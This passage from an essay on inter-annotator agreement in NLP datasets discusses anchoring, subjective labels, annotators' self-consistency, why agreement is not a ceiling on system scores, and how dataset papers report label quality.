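| Expert | – | 82.7 | – | 65.1 |

All figures are F1 scores, and the averages are calculated from the published results. The expert worked alone, so there is no agreement figure.

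The language model had by far the highest agreement on both tasks, but on the easier one its labels produced the lowest average score, by a small margin. On the harder task, its labels did slightly better than the students'. Most of that lead comes from a system that used the same Gemma model, and without that system the averages are 61.4 and 61.2. Labels with agreement of 90 and 50 were therefore about equally useful.

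System scores measure label quality only indirectly, because a system can learn well from labels that contain some random errors. The high agreement is between five runs of one model, which are more like one person answering five times than like five people, so it measures how consistent the model is with itself. A model that applied the same wrong interpretation of the task in every run would also score close to 100.

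### Reviewers who see earlier labels

A reviewer who sees the workers' labels before deciding may keep one that they would not have chosen themselves, an effect called anchoring. If two reviewers see the same workers' labels, anchoring raises their agreement even when it doesn't improve the labels.

For example, suppose a draft is right on 80% of yes-or-no items, and two reviewers working alone would each also be right on 80%, with all three making errors independently. Without the draft, the reviewers agree on 68% of items. If each accepts the draft on a random three-quarters of the items, they agree on 86%, but each is still right on only 80%.

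The expert in the restaurant study worked from existing labels and left 93% unchanged, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10. By comparison, two experts who labelled other sentences from scratch on the same task had an F1 of 72.

Anchoring may explain part of this difference, but Donhauser and colleagues did not test for it. The same expert had already helped curate the existing labels. A reviewer may also reasonably accept a span that they would have marked slightly differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the reviewer label some items before seeing the draft, or by planting known errors in the draft and counting how many the reviewer catches.

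Discussion between annotators can have a similar effect. The two experts who labelled from scratch compared their disagreements after each of five batches and refined the guidelines. Their agreement on the harder task rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last, but their agreement on aspect and sentiment alone rose only from 84 to 86. They had mainly settled which words to mark, for example whether a job title counts as naming the service. This makes the labels more consistent but does not show that the experts understood the reviews better.

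### Questions without a single right answer

Some disagreement comes from the question itself. If 60% of people would call a leopard yellow and 40% would not, two people chosen at random would agree 52% of the time. Two separate groups of 101 people would reach the same majority answer about 96% of the time. The consolidated label is highly repeatable, but it doesn't show that 40% of people disagree with it.

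Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, collected about ten crowd judgements on each of nearly 18,000 statements about the properties of things. They labelled 154 of the statements themselves and could not agree on 23, even after discussion. They also listed reasons crowd workers might legitimately disagree, including vague words ("yellow" for a leopard) and ambiguous ones ("trumpeter", which can mean a musician or a bird).

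Agreement among the crowd was low, with an alpha of 0.31. To improve the labels, the researchers removed the answers of workers who contradicted themselves too often, for instance by saying both that flying is typical of penguins and that penguins cannot fly. A majority vote on the remaining answers had an F1 of 0.88 against the 131 statements on which the researchers had agreed. Discarding every contradictory answer instead gave higher agreement (an alpha of 0.34 rather than 0.21) but a slightly lower F1 (0.85).

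Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that good labels do not require high agreement. Their F1 of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer was "no" for 110 of the 131 statements, and answering "no" every time would have scored about 0.77. They also tried many filters on the same statements and reported the best, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.85 could easily be due to chance. Still, the voted labels were clearly better than most readers would expect from an alpha of 0.21.

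Low agreement on a statement was also only a rough guide to whether the disagreement was legitimate. The best measure they tested had an F1 of 0.59 at separating statements on which they expected disagreement from those on which they expected agreement.

Dropping disputed items, as SimpleQA and QUASI did, raises agreement too. Of the papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues surveyed, 9% filtered items this way. They advise first finding out why annotators disagree, because filtering can make a dataset less varied and majority voting can discard valid minority views. For subjective tasks, James suggests keeping the full distribution of answers. James also notes that people in different countries label English hate speech differently, so annotators from one country may agree partly because the group leaves out people who would disagree.

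### How often people agree with themselves

Two workers can disagree even when they hold the same view, because people also change their own answers. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time and matched each other 66.7% of the time.

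| Task | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement with other workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Whether one sentence entails another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

A simple model shows what this implies for agreement between people. Suppose that each time person $A$ sees an item, they choose label $c$ with probability $a_c$, without remembering their earlier answer, and person $B$ does the same with probability $b_c$. The chance that they agree is

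$$\sum_c a_c b_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_c a_c^2 + \sum_c b_c^2\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_c (a_c - b_c)^2$$

The first term is their average agreement with themselves, and the second grows with the difference between their usual answers. Under this model, people cannot on average agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. These workers disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time. Stable differences between them account for 7.5 of those percentage points, less than a quarter of the disagreement, and the other 25.8 would remain if they all had the same tendencies.

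Stable differences were largest for entailment, which researchers often treat as objective, and smaller for offensiveness and sentiment. Each task had only 50 items, so this pattern could be particular to the sample.

The researchers had also chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people probably change far fewer than a quarter of their answers in an ordinary dataset. Workers would look more consistent than the model assumes if they remembered their first answers, and less consistent if their views had changed. Researchers can rarely check this because few papers report self-agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that did in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

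They suggest using both kinds of agreement to diagnose a dataset. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, the question is probably subjective. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the question is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. Their own experiment did not confirm this. Two researchers who sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones often disagreed, and the final categories did not predict either kind of agreement.

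The scheme treats an item as straightforward and its labels as good when both kinds of agreement are high. Workers who all misread an instruction would also produce high agreement of both kinds, since they would give the same wrong answer each time.

### Agreement as a ceiling on system scores

A system can score higher than the agreement between annotators. Boguslav and Cohen identified 20 systems that had done so in a 2017 paper, which Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) cite in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Researchers often treat agreement as the highest score a system can reach, because they assume a system cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui found this claim in research papers, university lectures and textbook slides.

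A system can agree with each of two annotators more often than they agree with each other, because both annotators make random errors and the system need not. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more likely of two labels 80% of the time. They agree with each other on 68% of items, but a system that always picks the more likely label agrees with each of them on 80%.

Richie and colleagues tested this with two simulated annotators who applied the same rule with random variation. They trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 new ones. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves.

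They then varied the annotators' consistency, how much the annotators differed from each other, whether the model lacked information the annotators used, and whether its answers were also random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Its lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes", because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. It fell short mainly when it lacked important information or gave random answers.

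Agreement still helps predict scores, because noisy labels lower both. In the first simulation, the correlation between annotator agreement and model score was 0.48.

Richie and colleagues scored the model against single annotators, but most benchmarks use consolidated labels. With the same 80% accuracy and reference labels from a majority of three, the earlier voting formula gives these scores:

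| Compared with the reference labels | Expected match |
|---|---|
| Another single worker | 74% |
| A majority of three other workers | 81% |
| A system that is always right | 90% |

Consolidated agreement is therefore not a ceiling on system scores either. A perfect system's score equals the accuracy of the reference labels. When errors are independent, that accuracy is higher than the agreement between two sets of labels.

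When workers share errors, a system that makes the same errors can score higher than one that is always right. In the example where workers misread 20% of the items, a system that is always right scores 79.9% against the majority labels. A system that has learned the misreading scores 99.9%, although it is right on only 80% of the items. An unusually high score may therefore mean that the system has learned the workers' errors.

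Confusing single ratings with consolidated ones can also lead researchers to abandon a benchmark too soon. Richie and colleagues cite Hill and colleagues, who introduced the word-pair set SimLex-999 in 2015, partly because systems had matched the agreement between annotators on older sets such as WordSim-353. But WordSim-353 uses mean ratings, which are much more reliable than single ones. Wong and Paritosh put the reliability of a mean of 13 ratings at 0.95. A system that output the true similarities would correlate with such means at about $\sqrt{0.95} = 0.97$, so there was probably still room to improve.

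### What dataset papers report

The most direct way to check whether labels are right is to inspect a sample and publish the error rate. Klie and colleagues found that only 18% of papers with human annotation did so. The median reported error rate was 6%.

These checks can also be wrong. TACRED's creators inspected 300 examples from the dataset, which labels relations between people, organisations and other entities, and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos later inspected every example and put the figure at 23.9%. A sample of 300 has a margin of error of only about three percentage points, too small to explain the gap, although Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples. The two teams probably had different standards for what counted as an error, which a larger sample would not have fixed. When the people who wrote the labelling instructions inspect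 the labels, they can miss the same errors as the original annotators.

Agreement figures are also often based on small samples. In the papers surveyed by Klie and colleagues, half of the figures calculated on only part of a dataset used 200 items or fewer. No paper gave a confidence interval, and about half of those that reported agreement did not interpret it. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, both for agreement and for errors, and setting a target for agreement before the work starts. They acknowledge that only one person labelled the papers for their survey, so it has no agreement figure.

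James recommends reporting evidence of validity alongside agreement, such as examples of ambiguous items or a comparison with an outside source. A paper should also describe how the researchers recruited, trained and paid the annotators, so readers can judge whether the annotators might share a bias. James also cites Wong and Paritosh's k-rater reliability, which measures agreement for consolidated labels.

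Both papers recommend preserving disagreement, and Klie and colleagues advise publishing every annotator's labels as well as the consolidated ones. Other researchers can then try a different matching rule or voting method, audit the matches by hand, and look for groups of annotators whom the majority outvoted.
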